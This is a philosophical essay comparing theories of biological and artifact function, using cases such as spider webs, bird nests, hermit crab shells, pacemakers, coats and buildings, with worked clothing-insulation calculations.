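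A trait can have a function without being indispensable. People can live without sight, but sighted people organize much of their lives around it, so eyes still have the function of responding to light. A spider might likewise get by for a while without a web, but the web catches its food, and the spider uses some of the energy from that food to repair the web or spin another. The web therefore seems to have a function too, provided that something outside the spider's skin can belong to the closed system.

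Mossio and colleagues call a thing useful, rather than functional, if it helps to maintain a system that does not help to produce it. Their examples include oxygen, food and gravity. A coat from a shop seems to be only useful, not functional, in this sense, as mild weather is, because the wearer's body didn't make it. Mossio and colleagues expected their account to extend to artifacts but left the details for later work. Bich's *Biological Organization*, a more recent statement of the approach, contrasts organisms, which produce and repair their own parts, with human artifacts, which come from an outside maker.

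On the organizational account, a sweater that a man knits for himself might have a function, because his body helped produce it. If he gives it to his sister, it becomes merely useful, although it keeps her just as warm. It would be odd if a sweater could lose its function by being given away, and this is the main difficulty that artifacts pose for the account.

A defender could reply by choosing a larger system. Mossio and colleagues do something similar when they say that the nose, which primarily functions to warm and moisten air, may have a secondary function of holding up eyeglasses. The secondary function belongs to a more complex way of staying alive that includes opticians. A society in which people make clothes for one another might similarly help to maintain both its members and its clothes. But the defender would then have to show that a society is a self-maintaining system of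 the right kind. The larger system also brings back the heart's thumping, an effect that functions were supposed to exclude. Mossio and colleagues accept that it could have a secondary function where doctors listen to it.

### A nest for the next generation

Some traits do little or nothing for the animal that produces them. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, discuss semen. The father's body produces it but doesn't need it to stay alive, and the offspring that needs it to exist doesn't produce it. The philosopher Craig Delancey had concluded that the organizational account needs two definitions of function, one for traits that sustain their owner and another for traits that help make a new organism.

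A bird's nest raises the same problem. The nest a reed warbler builds is mainly for her chicks, which had no part in building it.

Saborido and colleagues answer that a self-maintaining system can last longer than a single animal. A part always takes some time to help maintain the system that maintains it. This takes seconds for the lungs but days for the stomach, because people can go much longer without food than without air. A body also replaces much of its material and changes its shape over a lifetime, but it still counts as one system because each stage passes its organization on to the next through a material connection. Parents and offspring have such a connection too, since the offspring grows from parts of its parents. Saborido and colleagues therefore regard parent and offspring together as a longer-lived system, which maintains itself partly by reproducing.

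A warbler's nest protects a chick that grows into an adult and builds another nest. The egg materially connects the generations, so the nest has a function in the system that includes both. A cuckoo chick in the same nest gets the same warmth, but the nest is only useful to it and has no function for it, because the cuckoo didn't grow from any part of a warbler and will never build a nest.

Artiga and Martinez object that this turns the organizational account into another historical one. A line of descent connects one warbler's nest to the next, and the claim that nests exist because earlier nests raised chicks is the selected-effects account. Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that closure is a pattern of dependence described without reference to time. The heart maintains the lungs, which a moment later maintain the heart. Strictly speaking, this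 is a chain of events, which becomes a circle only if one treats the later heart as the same heart. They think one can treat traits in parents and offspring the same way.

They are right that every such circle takes time. But the later heart is in the same chest as the earlier one, while the later nest is a new pile of grass and reeds built by a different bird. The two nests are the same only in type. The other accounts don't need to treat them as the same thing. On the selected-effects account, a nest gets its function from the parent's inherited way of building, which selection favored because it protected young. On the goal-contribution account, it is enough that nests regularly help warblers reproduce.

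### Serving an organism's goals

Piccinini developed the goal-contribution account with Garson and Corey Maley, and he and Maley published a full version in 2017. The abstract of an earlier draft, *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, defines functions as stable contributions to the objective goals of organisms that belong to a biological population. A function therefore requires organisms with a goal, a type of thing that contributes to that goal, and enough regularity to rule out luck. The definition does not require the thing to be part of the organism, and Maley and Piccinini meant it to cover artifacts as well as biological traits.

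Webs help spiders survive, which is a biological goal. Biological goals don't require a mind. Spiders have the goal of survival in the sense that a population of them must pursue it to continue existing, whether or not any spider wants to survive. In the chapter *Functional Mechanisms*, Piccinini adds that organisms can also have nonbiological goals, meaning any they pursue besides survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A child who wants to fly a kite has such a goal, and the kite serves it even though it doesn't obviously help anyone survive or reproduce.

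Goals of this kind, which Coelho Mollo calls subjective, can differ from person to person and change quickly. This makes it easy to explain how users give artifacts functions. A winter coat that a theater company regularly uses on stage has the function of making an actor look cold or rich, whatever the tailor intended. But wanting an artifact to do something is not enough to give it that function. A lucky charm doesn't help its owner win the lottery, so that can't be its function on this account, even if people buy it only for that reason. If it regularly calms people who want to be calm, calming them could be its function.

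The main objection is that the account doesn't distinguish functions from accidents. Mossio and colleagues raise it against older goal theories, and Rubner (2023), in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, against the version by Garson, Maley and Piccinini. Requiring regularity excludes one-off luck, but not regular benefits that nobody intended and selection never favored. For example, reed warblers' nests regularly help cuckoos reproduce, but that doesn't seem to be their function.

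Piccinini, in *Function Drives Structural Development*, describes functions as contributions to the goals of organisms within particular groups in a population. A defender of this account could use this restriction to say that a warbler's nest has its function relative to warblers, or could accept that the nest has a second function relative to cuckoos. The second option seems better for artifacts, since people who want different things often use the same object. But the defender then has to give up the idea that an artifact always has a single function.

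Rubner's account is stricter about regularity. He says a thing's function is a typical way in which things of its type contribute to a goal in given circumstances, where "typical" means that nearly all of those that contribute do so in that way. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, but nearly all sperm that contribute to reproduction do so by fertilizing one, so that is their function. Helping with diagnosis isn't one of the heart's functions, even though a heart's sound may reveal a disease and save a patient's life, because most hearts are healthy even in a doctor's office, and a healthy heart's sound doesn't save anyone. Mossio and colleagues allow that it could be one.

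### Three tests

The accounts agree about a spider's web that the wind has half torn away, at least if webs can count as parts of the spider's system on the organizational account. They disagree about an intact web that has never caught anything and about a newly invented chestnut-peeling machine that is unlike any earlier tool, especially if the machine doesn't work.

| Case | Selected effects | Organizational | Goal contribution |
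|---|---|---|---|
| Torn web | Has its function and malfunctions | Has its function and malfunctions | Has its function and malfunctions |
| Sound web that has never caught anything | Has its function, no malfunction | Has its function, but may count as malfunctioning | Has its function, no malfunction if no insects have come |
| New machine that works | Function derives from the inventor's intention | Useful, with a function at most for the inventor | Has a function if it regularly serves someone's goals |
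| New machine that never works | Has its function and fails at it | No function | Probably no function, so it can't malfunction |

On the selected-effects account, a spider web torn by the wind keeps its function because the damage doesn't change the history of the spinning apparatus. On the organizational account, a part malfunctions when the system still produces it but it no longer contributes to the system's upkeep. The goal-contribution account is the most specific about how much damage counts as a malfunction. If a spider needs three flies a day, a torn web that catches one is malfunctioning, but a web with a small hole that still catches four is not. Piccinini thinks no rival account explains how well a thing has to work.

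Piccinini discusses a complication for his standard in the blog post *Teleological Functions*. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma pointed out that a stomach can stop digesting because its owner is exercising hard or because poison has paralyzed it. The stomach contributes equally little to its owner's goals in both cases, but it is malfunctioning only when poisoned. Piccinini answers that only exercise involves a trade-off, in which one part slows down so that something more urgent can happen.

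This answer is less convincing for artifacts. Suppose someone needs to mend a torn coat and buy food, can afford only one, and buys food. The coat is still defective, even though its owner had more urgent needs. Piccinini could say that such trade-offs rule out malfunction only among parts of a single system that share its resources. The coat would then correctly count as defective. For the web, the answer would depend on whether it is part of the spider. If it is, a web that stays torn because the spider is putting its energy into eggs might not be malfunctioning.

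A web that has never caught anything is an easy case for the selected-effects account, because a web can have a derived proper function without ever performing it. Rubner can handle the case easily too, by treating the web like a sperm that never meets an egg. He also asks whether a thing would do its job in the relevant circumstances, so a sound web doesn't count as defective if no insects come.

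The organizational account has more trouble. If a part malfunctions whenever it fails to contribute to the system that produced it, then a perfect web in a place without insects is malfunctioning. Mossio and colleagues could reply that what maintains a system depends on its surroundings, and that the web would feed the spider where such spiders usually live. That seems right, but their definition of malfunction would have to include this condition about surroundings.

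If insects disappeared everywhere and some spiders survived on other food, webs in general would keep their function on the selected-effects account, at least for a long time, because selection favored spinning in the past. Mossio and colleagues would say that webs used to have a function. The same follows from the goal-contribution account, since webs would no longer regularly contribute to anything. Capraru proposes adding a condition about goals to the historical account, partly so that functions can lapse. He also wants a single definition to cover functions that come from evolution and those that come from human intentions.

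**The chestnut peeler.** If the machine works, it is a problem only for the organizational account, for the same reason as the sweater. If it jams on the first chestnut and never peels one, it is a problem for the goal-contribution account too. The inventor would surely say, correctly, that the machine doesn't work. But on that account it seems to have no function, and so can't malfunction, because no machine of its type has ever served anyone's goals.

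If the machine is a peeler only because it is for peeling, its function can't be explained by saying that peelers in general regularly serve people's goals. Rubner sorts things into types by their structure, which works for hearts and probably for webs, but not for tools. Coelho Mollo notes that corkscrews may share a function although their parts and materials are quite different, and people call them all corkscrews because of what they are for.

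It is more natural to say that the machine is for peeling because its inventor meant it to be. This fits the selected-effects account, in which the inventor's intention can give the machine its function. A defender of the goal-contribution account could also let intention give prototypes their functions, and require regular success only of established tools. That change would be sensible, but it would make the maker's intention an independent source of functions.

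### Which accounts make the web's function real but derived?

On the selected-effects account, a spider web's function is real because it depends on what happened to earlier spiders, not on what an observer thinks. The function is also derived, because the history behind it belongs to the spider's spinning apparatus or, for a tool, to an intention and the mind that formed it. But a heart also owes its function to history, so the account doesn't by itself explain why a heart's function is intrinsic and a web's is derived. The account also explains makers' contributions better than users'. A coat used by a theater company would still have the function of keeping someone warm, and the company's purposes would count most clearly if it altered the coat for the stage.

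If the web is part of the closed system it helps to maintain, the organizational account also gives it a real function, but one that is intrinsic, like the heart's, rather than derived. Otherwise the web is merely useful. If every useful contribution counted as a derived function, oxygen and gravity would have derived functions too, so the account would need a further condition to distinguish artifacts such as coats from background conditions such as the weather.

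The goal-contribution account best fits the description "real but derived." Coats really do keep people warm, but the goal of keeping warm belongs to the people. A heart's function is intrinsic because the heart is part of the organism whose goals it serves, whereas a coat's function is derived because the coat presumably is not part of its wearer. The account also allows an artifact to get its function from either its maker or its user, as long as it regularly serves that individual's goals.

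All of this assumes that organisms really have goals. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that functions depend on goals, and that goals are real features of the world. A skeptic might reply that people only read goals into creatures such as spiders. In that case, the spider's goal of eating would not be real, and neither would the web's function.

The organizational account may help here, even though it doesn't itself cover derived functions. Mossio and colleagues argue that a self-maintaining system has goals because it exists only as long as it stays within certain conditions, whether or not anyone is watching. Dong and Piccinini consider this account largely compatible with the goal-contribution account, since they regard self-maintenance as roughly the same as survival and development. The organizational account could therefore explain why a spider has the goal of staying alive, and the goal-contribution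 account could explain how a web gets a function by contributing to that goal. This combination works well for webs and for coats that keep out the cold. It can't fully explain a child's kite, because staying alive doesn't require the child to want to fly one.

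## When an artifact is part of an organism and when it is only used by one

The goal-contribution account treats a coat's function as derived because it assumes that the coat isn't part of its wearer. Anyone who thinks that artifacts extend their makers has to defend that assumption or give it up. If they give it up, an artifact's function would be intrinsic, like a heart's. If they defend it, the function stays derived, but a web is an organ only figuratively, and saying so adds little to the undisputed claim that spiders use webs.

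Biological theories don't settle whether an artifact is part of an organism or only used by one. Turner counts structures that do physiological work as parts of an extended organism. Niche construction theory usually treats them as part of the environment, which makes them possessions rather than parts. Dawkins's concept of the extended phenotype is compatible with either view.

Laland and colleagues, including Turner, say that homeostasis distinguishes the extended organism from the extended phenotype. The dark color of a caddisfly's case, for example, can be an extended phenotype, but it doesn't keep any condition steady, so it gives no reason to count the case as part of an extended organism.

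### Four cases

One might count a thing as part of an organism because the organism made it, maintains it, needs it, regulates it (by counteracting changes in it) or is attached to it.

An oyster's shell meets every criterion for being part of the oyster. The oyster's soft tissue secretes the shell, thickens it and repairs chips, and a muscle holds the two halves shut when danger is near. A hermit crab moves into an empty shell. It can't repair or enlarge the shell, so it has to look for another when it grows too big.

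Some diving insects, including the water boatman, breathe from air that they trap among tiny hairs on the abdomen. Di Paolo (2008) describes in *Extended Life* how the bubble refills. As the insect breathes, the pressure of oxygen in the bubble falls below that in the water, so more oxygen diffuses in. He says that such a bubble could work indefinitely, which is true only where very dense hairs keep it from shrinking. An ordinary bubble slowly loses nitrogen to the water, so the insect has to return to the surface for more air.

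A cardiac pacemaker is a device that surgeons usually place under the skin of the chest, with wires running to the heart. It monitors the heartbeat and sends a small electrical pulse when a beat is late. Some patients would die without one, but their bodies do nothing to keep it running, and doctors have to replace it when the battery runs down, often after about ten years.

| | Oyster's shell | Hermit crab's shell | Insect's air bubble | Pacemaker |
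|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the organism | Yes | No | Gathered, not made | No |
| Maintained by it | Yes | No | Yes, by surfacing | No |
| Needed by it | Yes | Yes | Yes, under water | Yes, for some patients |
| Regulated by it | Yes | Only by swapping shells | Yes, by surfacing when air runs low | No, the device regulates the heart |
| Attached to it | Yes | Gripped, but removable | Held by hairs | Yes |

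A diving insect's air bubble can be called an organ because it functions as a gill, with oxygen entering from the water through the bubble's surface. Nobody considers the air in a lung an organ, but in a lung, living tissue provides the surface where oxygen enters.

### Sorting out the criteria

Attachment is the easiest criterion to reject. McGinn imagines a deer that can take off its antlers and leave them at home, and he thinks they would still be part of its body. Red blood cells are a real example, since they are part of a dog without being attached to anything. A tick, however, can be firmly attached to the dog without being part of it.

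All four things are needed, so need doesn't distinguish the things that are part of an organism from those it only uses. Holt gives the example of plants, which need the sun, though the sun is not part of any plant and doesn't depend on plants.

Whether an organism made a thing is a poor guide to whether the thing is part of it. A snake makes its skin, but the skin is no longer part of the snake once shed. A transplanted kidney becomes part of the patient even though it grew in someone else. Surgeons also implant pacemakers, which, like the kidney, the patient needs but did not make. The patient's blood feeds the kidney, the patient's cells help to repair it, and hormones adjust how much water it saves. The pacemaker gets no such upkeep. If the kidney is a part and the pacemaker isn't, the reason must be that the body maintains the kidney, regulates it, or does both.

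An implanted pacemaker is arguably something the patient uses rather than a part of the patient, because implanting it lets it do its job but doesn't change what it is for. A spare pacemaker in the hospital storeroom already has the function of correcting slow hearts, and it must get that function from the people who designed it or plan to use it.

### Loops that run outside the body

Di Paolo states more exactly what maintenance requires. He starts from the theory of autopoiesis, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. An autopoietic system physically produces itself and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, as a living cell does. Di Paolo looks for a network in which every process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. He calls this operational closure, and it closely resembles the organizational closure used in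 the organizational account of function. He also requires the processes to be precarious, meaning that each would run down without support from the rest of the network.

The diving insect's bubble meets this test well. The insect's hairs keep the air from floating away, and if the insect lost the air it would have to stop diving or drown. Di Paolo says the link with vital functions is so close that the living system itself "might be called extended". The bubble lets the insect stay under water longer, though at more risk than if it breathed normally.

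An empty snail shell, in contrast, can lie on the seabed for years without a hermit crab to keep it in existence, so it seems to fail Di Paolo's test. But oyster shells and skeletons also last for years after the animal dies. Di Paolo could reply that his test is about processes, not objects. The growth and repair of an oyster's shell do stop when the oyster dies, but wearing a shell is also a process, and it stops when the hermit crab leaves. If the network can include wearing the shell, the borrowed shell passes the test, along with nearly anything else that an animal carries around.

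A better test seems to be whether the organism keeps the object in working order. A living oyster repairs a chipped shell and living bone repairs a crack, but a hermit crab can only leave a cracked shell for a better one.

This is stricter than Di Paolo's view that a blind person with a cane is also well described as an extended system. He doesn't apply the idea to every new ability. A mammal that learns to climb trees has a new way of life, he says, but the forest has not become an extension of it. He lists the difference between a useful tool and a working organ among the open problems for his approach.

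Virgo, in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, defends a more general version of the idea, in which an organism is a network of processes that reaches beyond its body. The body still matters because it keeps the organism separate from its surroundings and from other organisms, and makes it a particular individual. On this view, a web could be part of the spider without being part of the spider's body.

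Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, argue that this misreads the theory. They think it was meant to pick out living beings as discrete bodies, separate from their environment. Villalobos (2019), in *Living beings as autopoietic bodies*, adds that this is a theoretical claim about what living beings are, not an attempt to define the word "life". I take it to be more like saying that water is H₂O.

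Villalobos and Razeto-Barry accept that living beings normally belong to broader autopoietic systems that include their environment. Both sides therefore think that the processes of self-maintenance extend beyond the skin. They disagree about whether the living being is the whole system or only the body within it.

An artifact's function may depend more on the wider system it belongs to than on whether we call it part of the organism. Holt borrows a point from the philosopher David Lewis, that a property can be extrinsic to one thing and intrinsic to a larger whole that includes it. Suppose a spider and its web together form a self-maintaining system. Catching flies is then an intrinsic function of the web within that system, even if that function is derived relative to the spider alone. This is an attractive way to keep both descriptions, but it works only if the spider and web really form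 a system. Describing them together doesn't establish that, since we can also describe a bat and its cave together without making the cave an organ.

### Where does the organism end?

Justin Garson's "liberality objection" is that closure is too easy to achieve, because many simple systems that don't seem to be alive would qualify. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a similar problem for autopoiesis, arguing that autocatalysis has its defining features. In autocatalysis, the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that reaction, so the process sustains itself as long as the ingredients last.

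The theory of closure may be defensible as biology if it was meant as a general model for guiding experiments, not as a strict definition. That defense doesn't help with artifacts, because whether a web's function is intrinsic depends on which things count as parts of the organism.

Artifacts make the problem worse because one loop of dependence leads to another. Holt points out that a beaver's dam depends on the beaver and helps to keep it alive, so on the organizational account the dam seems to be part of the beaver. But the dam also creates a pond, and the beaver eats water plants that grow there. The plants and the beaver depend on each other, so the plants seem to be part of the beaver too. She asks how a defender of the account could draw a line that isn't arbitrary between an organism's parts and the things it only uses.

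McGinn defines a body as whatever web of things enables an organism to survive. This includes a bat's cave and a bird's tree, and he wonders whether it also includes the air that birds fly through. Laland and colleagues go further and call it an "intriguing hypothesis" that the extended organism has no outer boundary short of the biosphere. They add that researchers will usually have to impose boundaries in practice, and that the idea of an individual is still useful. They also don't think it follows that all this niche construction forms a well-regulated whole.

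These caveats are sensible, but they don't remove the difficulty. If an organism extends through the whole biosphere, a spider and the fly in its web are parts of each other. Every useful thing would have an intrinsic function, and we could no longer distinguish an organism's parts, such as its lungs, from conditions that merely benefit it, such as mild weather.

Regulation is a better criterion for where the organism ends. Beavers patch a leaking dam but don't restore failing water plants, so the dam can be part of the beaver's system while the plants remain food. The line is blurry, since animals regulate some things only weakly, but it isn't arbitrary. It also fits the principle that Laland and colleagues use to distinguish the extended organism, which is homeostasis. If homeostasis makes the extended organism a single system, the organism shouldn't extend beyond what it regulates.

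Regulation helps with the liberality objection too. Holt's version of the organizational approach requires a system to control the relations between its parts, as a body does when it responds to a rise in blood sugar by releasing more insulin. Di Paolo likewise thinks that autopoiesis alone doesn't give an organism a point of view on its surroundings. He also requires adaptivity, the ability to detect that one's condition is heading toward the limits of survival and to do something about it. A simple autocatalytic reaction speeds up or dies out depending on its ingredients, but it doesn't adjust its activity to keep itself going.

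It is most useful to count a thing as part of an organism if the organism keeps it working and adjusts it as conditions change, and if the thing helps keep the organism alive. By this test, the oyster's shell and the insect's bubble are parts of the organism, but the hermit crab's shell and the pacemaker are not. A web is part of the spider if the spider mends and rebuilds it as needed. A termite mound is better described as an organ of water balance than as a lung, because the evidence that termites regulate water is stronger.

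On this test, the web is part of the spider, so its function is intrinsic to the system that includes it. This is a problem for anyone who holds that webs are both continuous with spiders and derived in function. The crab's borrowed shell clearly has a derived function, but it is much less continuous with the crab. A weakness of the test is that it does not distinguish upkeep by tissue from upkeep by behavior, so a tool might also pass if its owner depends on it and keeps it in good repair.

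### Working for another organism

Classifying a thing as either a part of an organism or a possession is too simple when the thing is itself alive. Holt argues that a part has an intrinsic purpose only if the system it helps maintain also controls how the part does this, as the body adjusts the heart rate when blood pressure changes. She argues that many traits of living things don't meet this condition because they serve another organism or a larger group.

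In dental plaque, for example, *Streptococcus gordonii* settles on the tooth and switches on genes that help to recruit another species, *Porphyromonas gingivalis*, to the colony. Bacteria in such colonies also regulate one another's behavior with signals, and they make substances that take energy to produce but benefit their neighbors. Bich and others have answered that the whole colony may be the individual, in which case these traits serve the system they belong to. Holt replies that each bacterium is still an individual too. A trait can serve both an intrinsic purpose of the colony and an extrinsic purpose of the bacterium.

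Such arrangements are common and can be nested. The mealybug *Planococcus* contains a bacterium, *Tremblaya*, which contains another bacterium, *Moranella*. To make one amino acid, *Tremblaya* starts the process, *Moranella* continues it and passes the product back, and the mealybug carries out the last step. Each partner keeps itself going and also works for the whole, which Holt calls cooperative purpose.

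Parasites are harder to classify, because the host gets no benefit. A female rhizocephalan barnacle grows inside a crab, sterilizes it and pushes an egg sac out under its abdomen, where a female crab would carry her own eggs. The crab grooms the barnacle's eggs, keeps water moving over them and helps the young disperse. Even male crabs grow a wider abdomen and do the same. The wider abdomen still protects the crab, but it also serves the barnacle.

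One could say that the changed behavior is part of the barnacle. Holt considers a similar argument about a fungus that makes an infected ant leave its colony, bite into a leaf about 25 cm above the forest floor and die there, where the fungus can spread its spores. The bite depends on the fungus and helps it reproduce, so it might count as a trait of the fungus. But the ant's jaws don't depend on the fungus to exist, and the infection destroys them along with the ant. The argument therefore works for events but not for body parts, much as Di Paolo's test gives different results for a shell and for wearing one. Counting the host's changed behavior as the parasite's trait also makes the conflict between them hard to describe, because the host would no longer have any traits that work against its own interests.

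Holt concludes that the ant's bite has an extrinsic purpose, which depends on how the fungus maintains itself and its lineage. She calls this competitive purpose. This is a problem for the organizational account because the bite does nothing to maintain the ant that produces it.

She distinguishes both of these from the purposes of artifacts, which she traces to a maker's intentions. That is right for a knife or a pacemaker, but nobody intended a snail's shell to house a hermit crab. The crab stays alive by using the shell for protection, so the shell's function, like that of the ant's bite, depends on another organism's self-maintenance. Unlike the empty shell, though, the ant has purposes of its own for the fungus to override.

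## Human clothes, tools and buildings

A coat, like a hermit crab's shell, protects a body that didn't grow it. It is probably the best human example of what Turner calls an adaptive boundary. Warm skin loses heat to cold air, and the body burns food to replace it. A coat slows the loss, so the body has less heat to replace.

People's need for this protection has little to do with culture. ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, a handbook chapter for engineers who heat and cool buildings, reports that people from very different climates prefer nearly the same temperature when they are similarly dressed and equally active. Someone sitting still feels comfortable at a skin temperature of about 33 to 34°C.

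### How much warmth an outfit provides

A person sitting quietly produces about 58 watts of heat per square meter of skin. Some of this heat leaves with the breath, and some evaporates moisture from the skin. Herrington and Burton, in *Physiological Tests*, put the loss from evaporation on the skin at about 7 watts per square meter for people resting in a cold room. Breathing removes about the same amount, which leaves roughly 44 watts per square meter to pass through the clothes.

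Heat flows outward only if the air is cooler than the skin. The better the insulation, the cooler the air can be before the body loses more heat than it makes:

air temperature = skin temperature − heat flow × insulation

Engineers measure the insulation of clothing in clo. Hodder Education Magazines' *Solution and notes* traces this unit to the comfort of a man's three-piece suit. With one clo of insulation, each watt per square meter requires a temperature difference of 0.155°C. Bare skin has some insulation too, because a thin layer of still air surrounds it. Counting this air, ASHRAE gives 0.72 clo for an unclothed person and 1.54 clo for someone in trousers, a long-sleeved shirt and a suit jacket. If the skin is at 33.5°C, the results are as follows:

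| | Total insulation | Difference between skin and air | Air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclothed | 0.72 clo | 4.9°C | 28.6°C |
| Trousers, shirt and suit jacket | 1.54 clo | 10.5°C | 23.0°C |

This ordinary outfit therefore lets a resting person stay warm in air that is 5.6°C cooler.

The figure for an unclothed person agrees well with other estimates. *The cardio‐respiratory effects of passive heating and the human thermoneutral zone* gives about 28°C as the temperature below which a resting person has to generate extra heat. The figure for the suit may be a degree or two too high, since the outfit provides nearly one clo of insulation, and one clo is supposed to keep a resting person comfortable at about 21°C. One reason may be that skin cools a little in a cool room and then loses less heat. In *HomoTherm*, Kearney, Mitchell and Maloney (2026) describe a more realistic model that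 calculates skin temperature for the head, trunk and limbs instead of assuming it.

Without clothes, a person in a 23°C room would have to produce about 108 watts per square meter, instead of 58, to keep their skin at 33.5°C. Over a whole adult body, the difference is about 90 watts. In practice the body would let its skin cool, partly by narrowing the blood vessels there. ASHRAE compares the greatest effect of this narrowing to that of a heavy sweater. A sweater can therefore reduce heat loss as much as a change in circulation does, which makes it a very clear case of extended physiology.

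Wind makes clothes slightly more valuable, because it strips away the layer of still air. *Clothing Test Methods* gives a formula for that layer's insulation at room temperature, where v is the speed of the air in centimeters per second:

insulation of the air = 1 ÷ (0.61 + 0.19√v) clo

In a breeze of 2.25 meters per second, the air provides only 0.29 clo of insulation. An unclothed person would then need air at about 31.5°C to stay warm. Someone in the suit would need about 25.3°C, assuming the wind didn't blow through the cloth.

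People also adjust their clothes. Kwon and Choi (2013), in *Clothing insulation and temperature, layer and mass of clothing*, asked 20 students to dress for comfort and then sit for an hour in a room at a set temperature. The students' clothes provided an average of 0.78 clo at 29°C and 2.10 clo at 14°C, the latter close to the calculated value of about 2.3 clo. Although the rooms differed by 15°C, the air next to the students' chests differed by only about 2°C. Some of this steadiness was to be expected because the students were told to dress for comfort, but it is still a good example of homeostasis by changing clothes.

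At 29°C, the students wore nearly half a kilogram of clothes, although by the calculation they needed none. Presumably they wore them more out of social convention than for warmth.

A coat seems better described as doing physiological work for its wearer than as being part of the wearer's body. The wearer mends it, buttons it and takes it off when it is too warm, which is some reason to count it as part of the wearer. But an unsold coat in a shop already has the function of keeping someone warm, just as a spare pacemaker already has the function of correcting a heartbeat. The coat's function must therefore come from the people who made it or expect to use it.

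### Are artifacts part of the human phenotype?

Early theories treated tools as organs. Kapp saw the hook as a copy of a bent finger, and in 1945 the mathematician Alfred Lotka described technology as human evolution continuing through organs outside the body. These theories don't explain why tools with the same purpose differ in design, just as the need for warmth explains why people wear coats but not why some coats have buttons and others have zippers.

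Evolutionary archaeology grew out of work by the archaeologist Robert Dunnell around 1980. Its members hold that artifacts are part of the human phenotype, and that evolutionary theory can therefore explain how they change. Two of them, Michael O'Brien and R. Lee Lyman, point out that biologists already count birds' nests and chimpanzees' twig tools as phenotypic, and argue that the same applies to human artifacts.

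Gabora (2013), in *The Fate of Evolutionary Archaeology*, finds it inconsistent that O'Brien and Lyman treat artifacts both as part of the human phenotype and as the evolving population. She doesn't object to calling artifacts phenotypic, but argues that a pot can't be both a trait and the thing that has the traits. If a pot is part of a person's phenotype, as a leg is, the evolving population consists of people. For pots to be a population in their own right, each pot would need something like genes of its own.

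Gabora also argues that artifacts inherit changes in a way that animals don't. If someone cuts off a rat's tail, its young still have normal tails. But once someone had put a handle on a cup, other people could make cups with handles. Artifacts can therefore change much faster than their makers' genes. In her comparison, the wind may be enough to predict where an empty boat will drift, but not where a boat with a motor and a crew will go, even though the wind still pushes on it.

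Evolutionary archaeologists could meet the first criticism by choosing one population and sticking to it. The second is harder to answer, because showing that cups are part of people's phenotype doesn't show that selection on people explains why cups have handles. A French accent is also part of a person's phenotype in the broad sense, but natural selection did not favor French accents.

Baumard, André and colleagues (2023), in *The Gene's-Eye View of Culture*, make a better case by giving genes a less direct role. Male bowerbirds build and decorate structures called bowers to attract females, and some now use plastic chips, coins and rifle shells. Plastic is too recent for selection to have favored alleles for using it, but selection did favor birds that could find things that impress females. Baumard and colleagues therefore count a bower with plastic chips as an extended phenotype. They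 argue that human genes similarly give people general goals, such as food and status, and general abilities, such as memory and planning. Tools, writing and cathedrals are ways of reaching those goals, so they can be extended phenotypes too.

Human artifacts differ from most animal artifacts in that people improve on what earlier generations left behind. Baumard and colleagues point out that this isn't unique to humans, since some land hermit crabs remodel their shells and later crabs move into them. Another difference is that many unrelated people may work on one artifact. Baumard and colleagues treat such an artifact as a joint phenotype, which is produced by several individuals whose interests partly conflict. A house may be a compromise between a resident who wants comfort and one who wants to impress visitors. When Notre-Dame de Paris was built, church leaders wanted an imposing building,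 while the people of Paris wanted to spend their money on other things.

Niche construction theorists come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Odling-Smee and Laland (2012), in *Ecological Inheritance and Cultural Inheritance*, write that very little human niche construction is extended phenotypic. In their view, extended phenotypes are biological adaptations, whereas people dig ditches and plant crops using knowledge learned from others. They add that an extended phenotype belongs to an individual, while almost every human artifact is the work of several people. *Niche construction in the human sciences* likewise distinguishes general abilities, such as learning and language, which are adaptations, from the particular things people do with them, which usually aren't.

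The point about individuals isn't very persuasive, since several beavers can build one dam and Dawkins still counts it as an extended phenotype. The point about knowledge is more serious. Both sides agree that selection shaped general abilities and not particular inventions, so they disagree mainly about what to call the inventions. Baumard and colleagues think Dawkins's test, which excludes architects' buildings, requires too close a match between genes and artifacts in a species as flexible as ours. But if a general goal and a general ability are enough, nearly anything people make on purpose is an extended phenotype, and the term would no longer distinguish beaver dams from most of what people make.

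Their argument works better as an explanation of function. A new kind of coat can get its function of keeping people warm from an evolved desire for warmth, even if there is no allele for making coats. A chameleon's new color gets its function in much the same way on Millikan's account. Niche construction theorists could accept this too. They already hold that learned practices can affect genes, as dairying probably did with lactase persistence, and a practice can do this without being an effect of those genes.

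### Buildings that start as plans

Odling-Smee and Turner (2011), in *Niche Construction Theory and Human Architecture*, accept that artifacts can be extended phenotypes, but say that human architecture also involves deliberate design and knowledge acquired through culture. Termites build without a plan, but an architect can draw a house, notice that rain would run into the kitchen, and change the drawing before construction starts. The architect can also use methods that engineers worked out centuries ago.

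Unlike a termite mound, a building can get its function from its architect's intentions. A new kind of roof that leaks from the first day is a bad roof because its architect meant it to keep out the rain. Similarly, a chestnut peeler that never works is a bad peeler because its designer meant it to peel chestnuts. A termite mound can be defective too, but only because of how termites' building evolved or what the colony needs.

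Culture also lets people borrow from other species, sometimes without understanding them very well. Mick Pearce designed the Eastgate Centre, an office and shopping complex in Harare that opened in 1996, drawing on the idea that termite mounds cool their nests. Turner's work later contradicted that idea, but the building stays fairly cool without conventional air conditioning because its fans bring in cold night air and its heavy concrete stores the coolness for the day. Pearce's mistake about termites did not change the purpose of his ventilation system.

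The designer's plan doesn't always determine an artifact's function, though. Odling-Smee and Turner emphasize that organisms and their constructed surroundings keep affecting each other. The residents of a house, for example, may turn a bedroom into an office or knock down a wall. Baumard and colleagues note that tourists now visit cathedrals that once served for worship and social control. If a town maintains an old church only as a concert hall, that function comes from the people who use it now, even though its builders didn't intend it.

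### Whose need does a cigarette serve?

A cigarette supplies nicotine to someone who wants it, but smoking also harms the body and eventually kills up to half of the people who don't quit. On the organizational account, the cigarette seems to have no function for the smoker, because it doesn't help to maintain the smoker's body. The goal-contribution account more naturally gives it the function of supplying nicotine, because cigarettes regularly serve the smoker's goal of getting it. Lung cancer is then a side effect, so a cigarette that helps to cause a tumor isn't defective, although one that won't light is.

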